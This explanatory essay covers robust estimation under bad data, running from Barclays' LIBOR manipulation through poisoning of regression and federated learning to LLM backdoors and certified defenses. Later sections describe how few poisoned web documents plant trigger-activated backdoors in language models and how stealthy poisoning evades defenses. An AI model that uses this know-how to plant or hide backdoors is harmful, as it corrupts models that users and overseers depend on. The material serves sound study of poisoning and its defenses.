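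Some traders at Barclays wanted the bank to submit numbers that the calculation would discard. On Friday, March 10, 2006, one asked for a very low three-month rate for the following Monday and added "preferably we get kicked out". The trader's desk had about $80 billion of contracts that depended on Monday's rate. If the payments covered three months, each basis point was worth about $2 million.

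On the Monday, the Barclays employee who submitted the rate told another trader, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting", meaning 4.90% instead of 4.91%. When one bank changes its submission by one basis point, the average moves by at most an eighth of a basis point. On $80 billion that is up to $250,000, and no check for gross errors would catch the change.

### What the regulators found

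The FSA counted at least 173 requests to Barclays' submitters about dollar LIBOR between January 2005 and May 2009, and at least 58 about Euribor. At least 14 traders made these requests. The FSA compared 111 of the dollar requests with what the bank then submitted and found that about 70% of the submissions matched the request, 14% did not, and the rest were unclear. One submitter admitted moving submissions by one or two basis points but thought Barclays could still have borrowed at those rates.

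The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2012), fined Barclays $200 million for attempted manipulation of benchmark interest rates and false reporting. These findings establish that Barclays tried to move the rates, but not how far it succeeded. In a later order against Lloyds TSB and HBOS, the CFTC found successful manipulation as well as attempts.

The criminal cases have mostly collapsed, with British courts quashing the convictions of eight men. The Supreme Court overturned two convictions in July 2025, and ABC News' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal threw out five more on October 7, 2026. Two days later, the court overturned the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader, according to *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned* (Harris-Davison, 2026). In the first seven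 cases, the judges had misdirected the juries. The CCRC (2026), which referred the cases back to the courts, also cited legal errors. The regulators' findings against Barclays come from separate settlements.

It is hard to prove that any single submission was false. Under LIBOR's definition, banks submitted a judgment about what they could pay, and more than one number could be an honest answer.

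### How far the rates could have moved

Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, estimated how much banks could have manipulated three-month rates. They took the daily submissions from January 2005 to June 2012, raised the lowest one, two or three to match that day's highest, and recalculated the rate. This measures what banks could have done with submissions inside the day's range, rather than what they did. The table gives the average change in basis points.

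| Rate | Banks in June 2012 | One bank | Three banks | Three banks, to June 2007 | Three banks, from July 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australian dollar LIBOR | 7 | 1.13 | 3.47 | 1.25 | 4.58 |
| US dollar LIBOR | 18 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.16 | 2.15 |
| Euribor | 43 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.74 |

A small panel's rate is easier to move because each bank supplies a larger share of the data. On the Australian panel, the rule trimmed fewer than three submissions at one end, so three banks could have moved the rate any distance by submitting figures outside the day's range.

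The last two columns differ because the submissions were more spread out during the financial crisis, when banks faced very different borrowing costs. Around the collapse of Lehman Brothers, the gap between the highest and lowest dollar submissions exceeded 100 basis points. Three banks could move the dollar rate 13 times as far after July 2007 as before, although the rule and its breakdown point were the same.

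A shift of half a basis point can be worth millions of euros to a bank. In September 2008, according to a newspaper report that Eisl and colleagues cite, Deutsche Bank calculated that it could make or lose €68 million for each basis point. The average effect of one bank on dollar LIBOR, 0.45 basis points, would have been worth about €31 million on those positions.

Replacing the trimmed mean with the median would have reduced the damage in the larger panels. Three banks could have moved dollar LIBOR by 1.14 basis points instead of 1.50, and Euribor by 0.27 instead of 0.54. In the Australian panel, though, three colluding banks did the most damage to the median and the least to the plain mean, because Eisl and colleagues kept false submissions within the day's range. For example, if eight honest submissions are the whole numbers from 1 to 8 and the three lowest banks all switch to 8, the mean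 rises by 2.25 and the median by 3.

They also found that most banks on the two LIBOR panels had their submissions included in the average only about half the time, and that banks often moved from one end of the ranking to the other. They concluded that it would be close to impossible to detect manipulation on a particular day from the submissions alone, and noted that investigators had relied on emails and phone calls.

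*UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (University of Amsterdam, 2017) describes later work with the research institute DIW Berlin showing that subsets of the panel banks could have colluded and that the rates remained vulnerable after reforms.

### False values in the middle

Barclays had a second motive, which led to a different kind of false value. When the crisis began, its submissions were higher than other banks', and journalists asked whether it was in trouble. According to the CFTC, senior managers told the submitters to lower their numbers to bring them closer to everyone else's.

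In the example with 16 banks, suppose a bank could really borrow only at 5.45% but submits 5.375%, the average of the honest rates that count. Its submission replaces 5.41% in the group that is averaged, which lowers the final rate by 0.44 basis points. Because 5.375% is in the middle of the list and 5.45% would have been an outlier, a test for unusual values would have flagged the honest submission instead of the false one.

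Barclays believed the other banks were also submitting rates that were too low. If it was right about most of them, the honest submissions were in the minority, and no method of averaging could have recovered the true cost of borrowing.

### Planted points in regression

Researchers have studied the same problem in regression, with much larger shares of bad data. Early attacks on regression models were designed to do as much damage as possible, so they tended to plant points at extreme values, which some defenses could detect and reject.

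*Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues, 2020) describes a defense that weights each point by how the data around it are arranged compared with the data around its neighbors. The defense cut the model's squared error by up to 76% compared with an undefended model. It assumes that an attacker moves points away from the normal data. The paper criticizes two earlier defenses for needing to be told how many of the points were clean, which a defender seldom knows.

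*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker who wants to avoid detection, because the attacker gains nothing if the defender notices the attack and discards the data. The attacker tries to make the model's predictions worse while keeping the planted points within the ordinary scatter around the true line. A parameter sets the balance between damage and stealth. The attacker knows the training data and the type of model but not which defense is in use.

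They ran the attack on four data sets:

| Data set | Training points | Predictor variables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interest rates on peer-to-peer loans | 3,361 | 88 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 |
| Energy use of appliances | 9,868 | 16 |

The share of planted points ranged from zero to 45%. The first three defenses were Huber's regression, TRIM and SEVER. TRIM repeatedly fits the model and keeps the points with the smallest errors. SEVER looks for points that pull the fit in the same unusual direction, much like the spectral filter. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured how much each defense reduced the model's error on fresh data compared with no defense.

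Stealthy attacks did less damage to an undefended model than crude ones did. But when the attacker put most of the weight on stealth, most defenses made the predictions worse than having no defense. Huber's method did poorly on every data set except the appliances data. Even against the crude attack, some defenses helped only when the share of planted points was low, for example below 15%. Small neural networks did no better than linear models.

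In a simple simulated example, TRIM received the exact number of planted points but still failed to remove some of them once their share passed about 24%. By then the planted points had pulled the fitted line so far that honest points had larger errors than planted ones.

### Why a defense can do harm

A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. In a very large sample, 80% of the values are standard normal and someone has planted the other 20% at a single point above the center. A simple version of TRIM finds a center that equals the average of the 80% of values closest to it. The table gives each method's error for crude values planted 100 standard deviations out and for discreet ones planted one standard deviation out.

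| Estimator | Planted at 100 | Planted at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 20 | 0.20 |
| Clipped score, k = 1.14 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Median | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average of the closest 80% | 0 | 0.44 |

The last rule removes every planted value in the crude attack, and its error is zero, but it removes none in the discreet attack. It instead discards a quarter of the honest values, mostly low ones, because about a third of honest values lie more than one standard deviation from the center. This adds to the upward shift and makes the error more than twice that of the plain mean.

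Another part of the loss in the experiments may come from how the defenses were set up. TRIM and SEVER must be told how many points to reject, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set this to 40% because the attacks went up to 45%. Even on clean data with normal errors, a fit to the best-fitting 60% of the points has nearly eight times the variance of ordinary least squares in large samples. For the Boston data, with 253 points and 13 predictors, random error in such a fit adds over 40% to the squared prediction error, compared with about 6% for least squares. A defender who had good reason to expect 5% contamination would reject fewer points and lose less accuracy.

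Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also proposed a defense, BayesClean. It rejects points that lie too far from the model's predictions, relative to how uncertain those predictions are, so it doesn't need to know the planted share. It held up better than most of the other defenses once more than 20 to 30% of the points were planted. However, the attacks targeted an undefended model, so these results can't show how BayesClean would do against an attacker who had studied it. NIST found the same weakness in many earlier defenses.

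### Updates from many devices

In federated learning, many phones or other devices train one shared model without handing over their data. Each device computes how the model should change to fit its own data and sends that change, called an update, to a server. An update is a list of numbers, one for each model parameter. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the model.

One compromised device can ruin the average by sending an enormous update, so researchers have proposed more robust ways to combine the updates. The server can take the median or a trimmed mean of each parameter separately. Another method, Krum, picks the single update with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbors. If there are n devices and the server expects up to f bad ones, Krum uses each update's n − f − 2 nearest neighbors.

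Suppose 100 devices train a model with 10,000 parameters, and 20 of the devices are compromised. Because people use their devices differently, the honest updates vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each parameter. Their average would raise each parameter by 0.30. The 20 compromised devices all send the same update, one standard deviation below the honest average in every parameter.

| How the server combines the updates | Average change in each parameter |
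| --- | --- |
| Mean of the honest devices only | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean, 20% cut at each end | −0.01 |
| Median | −0.02 |
| Krum | −0.70 |

With the plain mean, the model learns at a third of the proper speed. With the trimmed mean or the median it doesn't learn at all, and with Krum it moves in the wrong direction.

Krum fails because of how distances behave in many dimensions. The squared distance from an honest update to any other update, honest or bad, is about 20,000, while the bad updates are at distance zero from one another. Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its 78 nearest neighbors. The sum is about 1.56 million for an honest update and 1.18 million for a bad one, so Krum picks a bad one. It would do poorly even without an attack, because a single honest update is about 100 away from the honest average, while the required step has a length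 of only 30.

The damage in this example depends mostly on how much the honest devices disagree. If they agreed closely, with a standard deviation of 0.1, an attack of the same size in standard deviations would lower the median's step only from 0.30 to 0.27.

Robust combination can also hurt honest minorities, even when nobody is attacking. Suppose 10% of users write in a language nobody else uses, and their devices send an update of 1 for some parameter while all the others send 0. The mean is 0.1, so averaging the updates lets the model slowly learn the language, but the median is 0, so a model updated with the median never learns it.

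The example gives the attacker 20% of the devices, which may be hard to get. In a service with a million phones, the attacker would have to compromise 200,000. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that large shares are realistic for industrial sensors, since a company usually buys them from a few suppliers and many share the same flaw.

### The defenders' reply

These cases are all consistent with the theorems. The bad submissions never moved LIBOR further than a trimmed mean allows, and the median in the last two tables shifts by 0.32 standard deviations, its maximum bias when 20% of the data are bad.

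The finding that a defense can be worse than nothing depends on comparing methods under the same attack. An attacker who knows that the server or the analyst uses a plain mean can plant enormous values instead of discreet ones, which gives an error of 20 instead of 0.20 in the earlier table. The three robust rules keep the error below 0.5 in both columns. This argument for the robust rules is weaker where a person would notice enormous values and throw the data out, since the mean then faces only discreet attacks.

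The losses come from three gaps between what the theorems assume or guarantee and what the user needs. One is the spread of the clean data. Robust guarantees are stated in units of the clean standard deviation, so an error of 0.32 standard deviations matters little if banks differ by one basis point but a great deal if they differ by 50.

The guarantees also depend on the assumed shape of the honest data. The minority-language example breaks the assumption that honest updates are symmetric around their average. SEVER and other regression defenses have provable guarantees, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that real data seldom meet the assumptions when attackers also try to avoid detection. The experiments also went up to 45% contamination, far above the small fractions that the spectral filter's theorems cover.

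The third gap is between the error the theorem allows and the error the user can tolerate. If the user can tolerate an error of 0.05 standard deviations, no translation-equivariant estimator can guarantee it, even in an unlimited normal sample, once an attacker can add more than about 4% bad data or replace more than about 2%. One bank on a panel of 16 supplies about 6% of the data, which is above both limits.

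That gap can be closed with better data but not with a better estimator. For example, one defense in the regression experiments, DUTI, checks the training data against a small set of records known to be clean. It did well on three data sets but poorly on the Boston house prices, where it had only eight trusted records.

For LIBOR, a larger panel would have reduced each bank's share of the data. But Eisl and colleagues warned that it would also bring in banks with more varied borrowing costs, so honest submissions would be more spread out. They called for a central database of actual loans to check submissions against. The CFTC ordered Barclays to base its submissions mainly on its own transactions, which leaves less room for a plausible lie, and to keep its traders from discussing submissions with its submitters.

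## Whether a small share of the data is small where it matters

LIBOR was a single number, and every bank's submission went into the same calculation. Many methods give a separate answer for each input, and each answer depends mostly on the records that resemble that input. The contamination fraction ε is measured over the whole data set, so it can be tiny even when most of the records that determine one answer are bad.

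### A majority in a small window

Nonparametric regression fits a curve to data without assuming a formula for its shape. The simplest version estimates the curve's height at a point x by averaging the responses of all data points within some distance h of x. *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack* (Zhao and Wan, 2023) replaces the average with an M-estimator that uses Huber's penalty. The attacker it considers sees all the data, knows the method, and may change a limited number of responses to any values.

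In one example, 10,000 points lie at random between 0 and 1, the true curve is a sine wave, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The window extends h = 0.05 on each side of x, so it covers a tenth of the range and holds about 1,000 points. The breakdown point of one half applies inside the window, so an attacker who changes about 500 responses there, or 5% of the data, controls the height of the fitted curve at x.

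A narrower window follows the curve more closely, but fewer bad points are needed to control its estimate. Zhao and Wan's simulations with one predictor used h = 0.03 and gave points at the center of the window twice the weight of points at its edge, so the 42% of points nearest the center carried half the total weight.

| Window | Points inside | Bad responses needed | Share of all 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
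| One predictor, h = 0.05, equal weights | 1,000 | 500 | 5% |
| One predictor, h = 0.03, equal weights | 600 | 300 | 3% |
| One predictor, h = 0.03, more weight near the center | 600 | 250 | 2.5% |
| Two predictors, h = 0.1, equal weights | 314 | 157 | 1.6% |

The paper's example is consistent with this arithmetic. When the attacker split 500 changed responses between two places, about a quarter of the data in each window was bad, and the robust curve stayed much closer to the truth than ordinary averaging did. With 2,000 changed responses, the attacker had enough to fill both windows, and the robust curve had a spike at each place.

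An average over all inputs can hide such a spike. Zhao and Wan proved that with d predictors and a share ε of bad responses, no method can get the average squared error below the order of ε^((d+2)/(d+1)), or the largest error at any point below the order of ε^(1/(d+1)). Leaving out constants and ordinary sampling error, 1% bad responses give bounds of 0.001 and 0.1 with one predictor, and the bound on the largest error rises to about 0.66 with ten.

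The corrected estimator removes the spikes by keeping the slope below a limit, on the assumption that the true curve can't be too steep, and otherwise changes the first estimate as little as possible. The sine wave changes by at most 0.31 over a distance of 0.05, so good estimates just outside a captured window limit the possible heights inside it. In the simulations this worked against both scattered and concentrated attacks, but it takes a lot of computation when there are many predictors.

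The correction also requires neighboring inputs to have similar answers. The 1,000 categories in the earlier classifier are unrelated, so data from one category can't help correct another, and flipping six labels, only 0.06% of the data, is enough to make one category wrong.

### 250 documents

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, many of them from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker may publish documents there to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. If the trigger is rare enough, the attacker wrote every training document that contains it. The share of bad data among those documents is then 100%, even if it is tiny in the collection as a whole.

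We can't tell from this how many such documents a model needs before it learns the behavior. Earlier experiments were based on an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. A model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) typically learns from about 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A 0.1% share would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study below.

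Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

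The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The damage was measured by perplexity, which is high when each token of a text is hard to predict from the ones before it. Text was already visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
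| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200, although the largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor appeared after the models had seen roughly the same number of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the data set.

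Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they resumed training an existing model and poisoned the data to make it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, selected data set. Raising the number of clean examples there from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same training step, the attack needed more of them. They suggested that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the behavior, which would explain why the count matters more than the share.

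The behaviors in the study were simple, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers didn't test whether backdoors planted this early survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the study that it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors.

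### Where the share still counts

Later experiments suggest that the success of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples in some settings and on their share of the data in others. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) reports that across 161 fine-tuning runs, the number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor took hold, and that none did with fewer than 750.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complicated behavior that had to survive every later stage of training. In a model with four billion parameters, the backdoor worked on 20% of test prompts when poison made up 0.1% of the text, but on only 1.4% when there were 2,500 poisoned documents. That is ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment, so the number needed evidently depends on the behavior. The trend is rough, because each figure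 comes from a single run and the backdoor worked on only 0.8% of prompts with an intermediate amount of poison.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of fine-tuning attack and found that success tracked the share of poisoned examples, not their number. The attack gave the model a general leaning that needed no trigger, so clean examples affected its behavior on the same inputs as the poisoned ones and counteracted them, much as good values offset bad ones in a mean. A rare trigger removes this competition, which may explain why the results differ, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

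The share of corrupted data also affects a model's overall quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a controlled share ε of the training text and measured perplexity on clean text. The increase in perplexity over a matching clean model was roughly proportional to ε^a, where the non-integer exponent a depended on the model's size and the length of training.

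They also proved that a smooth training problem would generally give an exponent of 2. Contamination moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and near the best clean parameters the loss grows with the square of the distance from them. At the share in the 13-billion-parameter backdoor experiment, ε² is about 3 in a trillion. They trace the fractional exponent to heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry much of the information. Whatever the exponent, the law describes average quality on clean text, so it doesn't capture a backdoor triggered by a phrase that clean text never contains.

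*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) studies how an attacker can make up for a smaller poisoned share with a stronger trigger. In its model, the data form two normal clusters, and the attacker shifts a share ε of one cluster by a distance s (the trigger's strength) in the trigger direction and mislabels those points. For a linear classifier, the attack's success at small ε depends on εs², so cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times as strong. For a classifier that can also learn to respond to the square of a feature, success depends on εs⁴, and the same cut requires a trigger only 3.2 times as strong. Small neural networks showed the same ordering on image data.

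### Clean data that strengthens the poison

More clean data usually weakens the effect of a fixed amount of poison or leaves it unchanged. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where more clean data strengthens it. They instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German.

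They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, which cut the poisoned share from 100% to less than 5%. The fine-tuned copy gave German answers to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was zero when all the lists were clean, 59% when 30% were poisoned, and zero again when all were poisoned.

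The extra training time doesn't explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4% German. The kind of clean data mattered. Replacing all the clean lists with general question-and-answer data or removing the names from the prompts produced no German.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the request for numbers always occur together, so the data don't show which of them goes with German. The request makes up much more of the text than the name does, so linking German to the request takes a smaller change to the model. An ordinary question from Michael contains no request for numbers and therefore gets an English answer. The clean lists contain the request without the German, which leaves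 the name as the only explanation. In the regression, the fraction of the trait that shows up on an ordinary prompt with the trigger is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the request and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

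The effect isn't limited to language models. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits, using 500 mislabeled digits with a white patch in one corner. When tested on other digits with the patch, the network gave the attacker's label 10% of the time. After they added 9,000 clean digits to the training data, it did so 60% of the time.

Their evidence comes from small models and from poison they built themselves. One of the two language models learned the German backdoor without clean data once there were about 50,000 poisoned lists, and the other needed about 500 poisoned lists regardless of how many clean lists it saw. They also cite earlier experiments in which clean data weakened the poison.

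The result doesn't contradict the worst-case theorems. An attacker with a larger share of the data could plant the contrasting examples too, so the largest possible damage never grows as ε falls. But the result undermines the natural check of training a model on a suspect batch alone and accepting the batch if nothing bad happens.

### Two votes out of 57,477

A few records can also decide a ranking, even when no input is special. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a language model with score θ₁ beats one with score θ₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^(θ₂ − θ₁)).

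Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal changes which model ranks first. There are too many sets to try them all, so they used the idea behind the influence function to approximate each vote's effect on the gap between two models. They then removed the votes with the largest effect and recalculated the scores exactly.

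| Data set | Votes or games | Removals that change first place | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one of the two leading models lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets count heavily because, in the fit, each vote pulls on a model's score by the difference between the result and the predicted probability of winning. A loss to an equal opponent pulls with a force of 0.5, while a loss by a model with a predicted 90% chance of winning pulls with a force of 0.9.

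The search is approximate, so even smaller sets might exist in some of these datasets. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader, though. The breakdown point doesn't capture this fragility, because a small change in scores is enough to swap two leaders who are nearly tied. The top rankings on MT-bench were harder to change, and Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and carefully designed questions separated the models more clearly.

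Someone who wants to manipulate a ranking can usually add votes more easily than remove them. Huang and colleagues cite work showing that a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million can change the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking.

### Guarantees that count records

Defenders of worst-case guarantees can reply that a guarantee can give the number of records someone would have to add or remove to change a single prediction, instead of a share of the data.

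One way to get such a guarantee is to vote. Suppose the owner of a spam filter has 100,000 labeled messages, splits them into 100 parts and trains a separate filter on each. A fixed rule assigns each message to a part based only on its own content, so adding or removing one message affects only one part. The 100 filters then vote on each new message. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, nobody can change the result by adding or removing k messages as long as:

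k ≤ (n₁ − n₂ − 1)/2

If 70 filters vote "legitimate" and 30 vote "spam", the result holds when up to 19 filters change, because the vote is still 51 to 49 in the worst case. Changing 20 could produce a tie. Editing a training message counts as one removal and one addition, because the new content may send it to a different part of the training data, so the guarantee covers nine edits. If the filters split 52 to 48 on another message, the guarantee covers only one addition or removal.

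The certificate doesn't depend on what the bad messages contain, on how the clean messages are distributed, or on whether the attacker has seen the data. It applies the median's majority argument to models instead of numbers. The owner can compute the certificate from data that may already be poisoned. If an attacker planted at most 19 messages, the clean data would have given the same answer, though that answer could still be wrong.

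The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each filter learns from only a hundredth of the data. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, who introduced this method for neural networks as deep partition aggregation, tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training images. For at least half of the test images, the guarantee held against up to nine planted training images. On handwritten digits, which are easier to classify from few examples, it held against more than 500.

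The drawbacks are far greater for a large language model. Guaranteeing one prediction against 250 added documents takes at least 501 models that all agree. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them leaves about 520 million each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 1/500 the size of the original. All 501 models would have to run for every prediction, and a written answer consists of hundreds of predictions.

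The guarantee is also pessimistic, because it assumes that one planted document can control a model. If each of the small models needed 250 poisoned documents, as the larger ones in the experiments did, an attacker would have to plant about 63,000 to control a majority, but Souly and colleagues didn't test models that small.

### The bound from differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 to protect people whose records go into a published result. It adds randomness to a calculation so that adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^λ. (The usual symbol is ε, which here already stands for the contamination fraction.) Each further record can raise it by the same factor again, so for k records:

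P(result with k records changed) ≤ e^(kλ) × P(result on clean data)

This protects privacy and also limits poisoning. Suppose λ is 0.1 and training on clean data has a 0.1% chance of producing a model that approves a particular fraudulent payment.

| Records added or removed | Largest factor | Highest possible chance of approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 20 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
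| 50 | 148 | 15% |
| 70 | 1,097 | no useful limit |

The protection weakens gradually as k grows, whereas the voting certificate holds fully up to its limit and guarantees nothing beyond it. The protection also covers every possible result at once, including predictions nobody has thought to check.

For simple statistics, this protection reduces accuracy only slightly. To publish how many of a million patients took a certain drug, with λ = 0.1, a hospital can add random noise that is typically about ten patients in size. Keeping the factor for 250 changed records below 10 requires a λ of about 0.009, which raises the noise to about 110 patients, or 0.01% of the million.

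Training a language model this way reduces its abilities much more. VaultGemma, which Google released in 2025, has a billion parameters and a λ of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with a tiny allowance for failure. Google likened its abilities to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The poisoned documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, so each would typically take up at least two sequences. Under the bound, one such document could raise the probability of a result by a factor of up to 55. For 250 documents, the factor has more than 400 digits, so the bound gives no useful guarantee against an attack of that size, though the attack might still fail.

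Differential privacy also limits how reliably a procedure can name the leader when a few votes decide the ranking. Suppose a procedure with λ = 0.1 names the true leader with probability p, both on the full Chatbot Arena data and after the two decisive votes are removed. On the full data, it names the other model with probability at most 1 − p. Removing the two votes makes that model the true leader, so the procedure must then name it with probability p, but the removal can raise the probability by a factor of at most e^0.2, or 1.22. Therefore p ≤ 1.22(1 − p), so p is at most 55%. For MT-bench, where changing the leader took 92 removals, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 99.99%.
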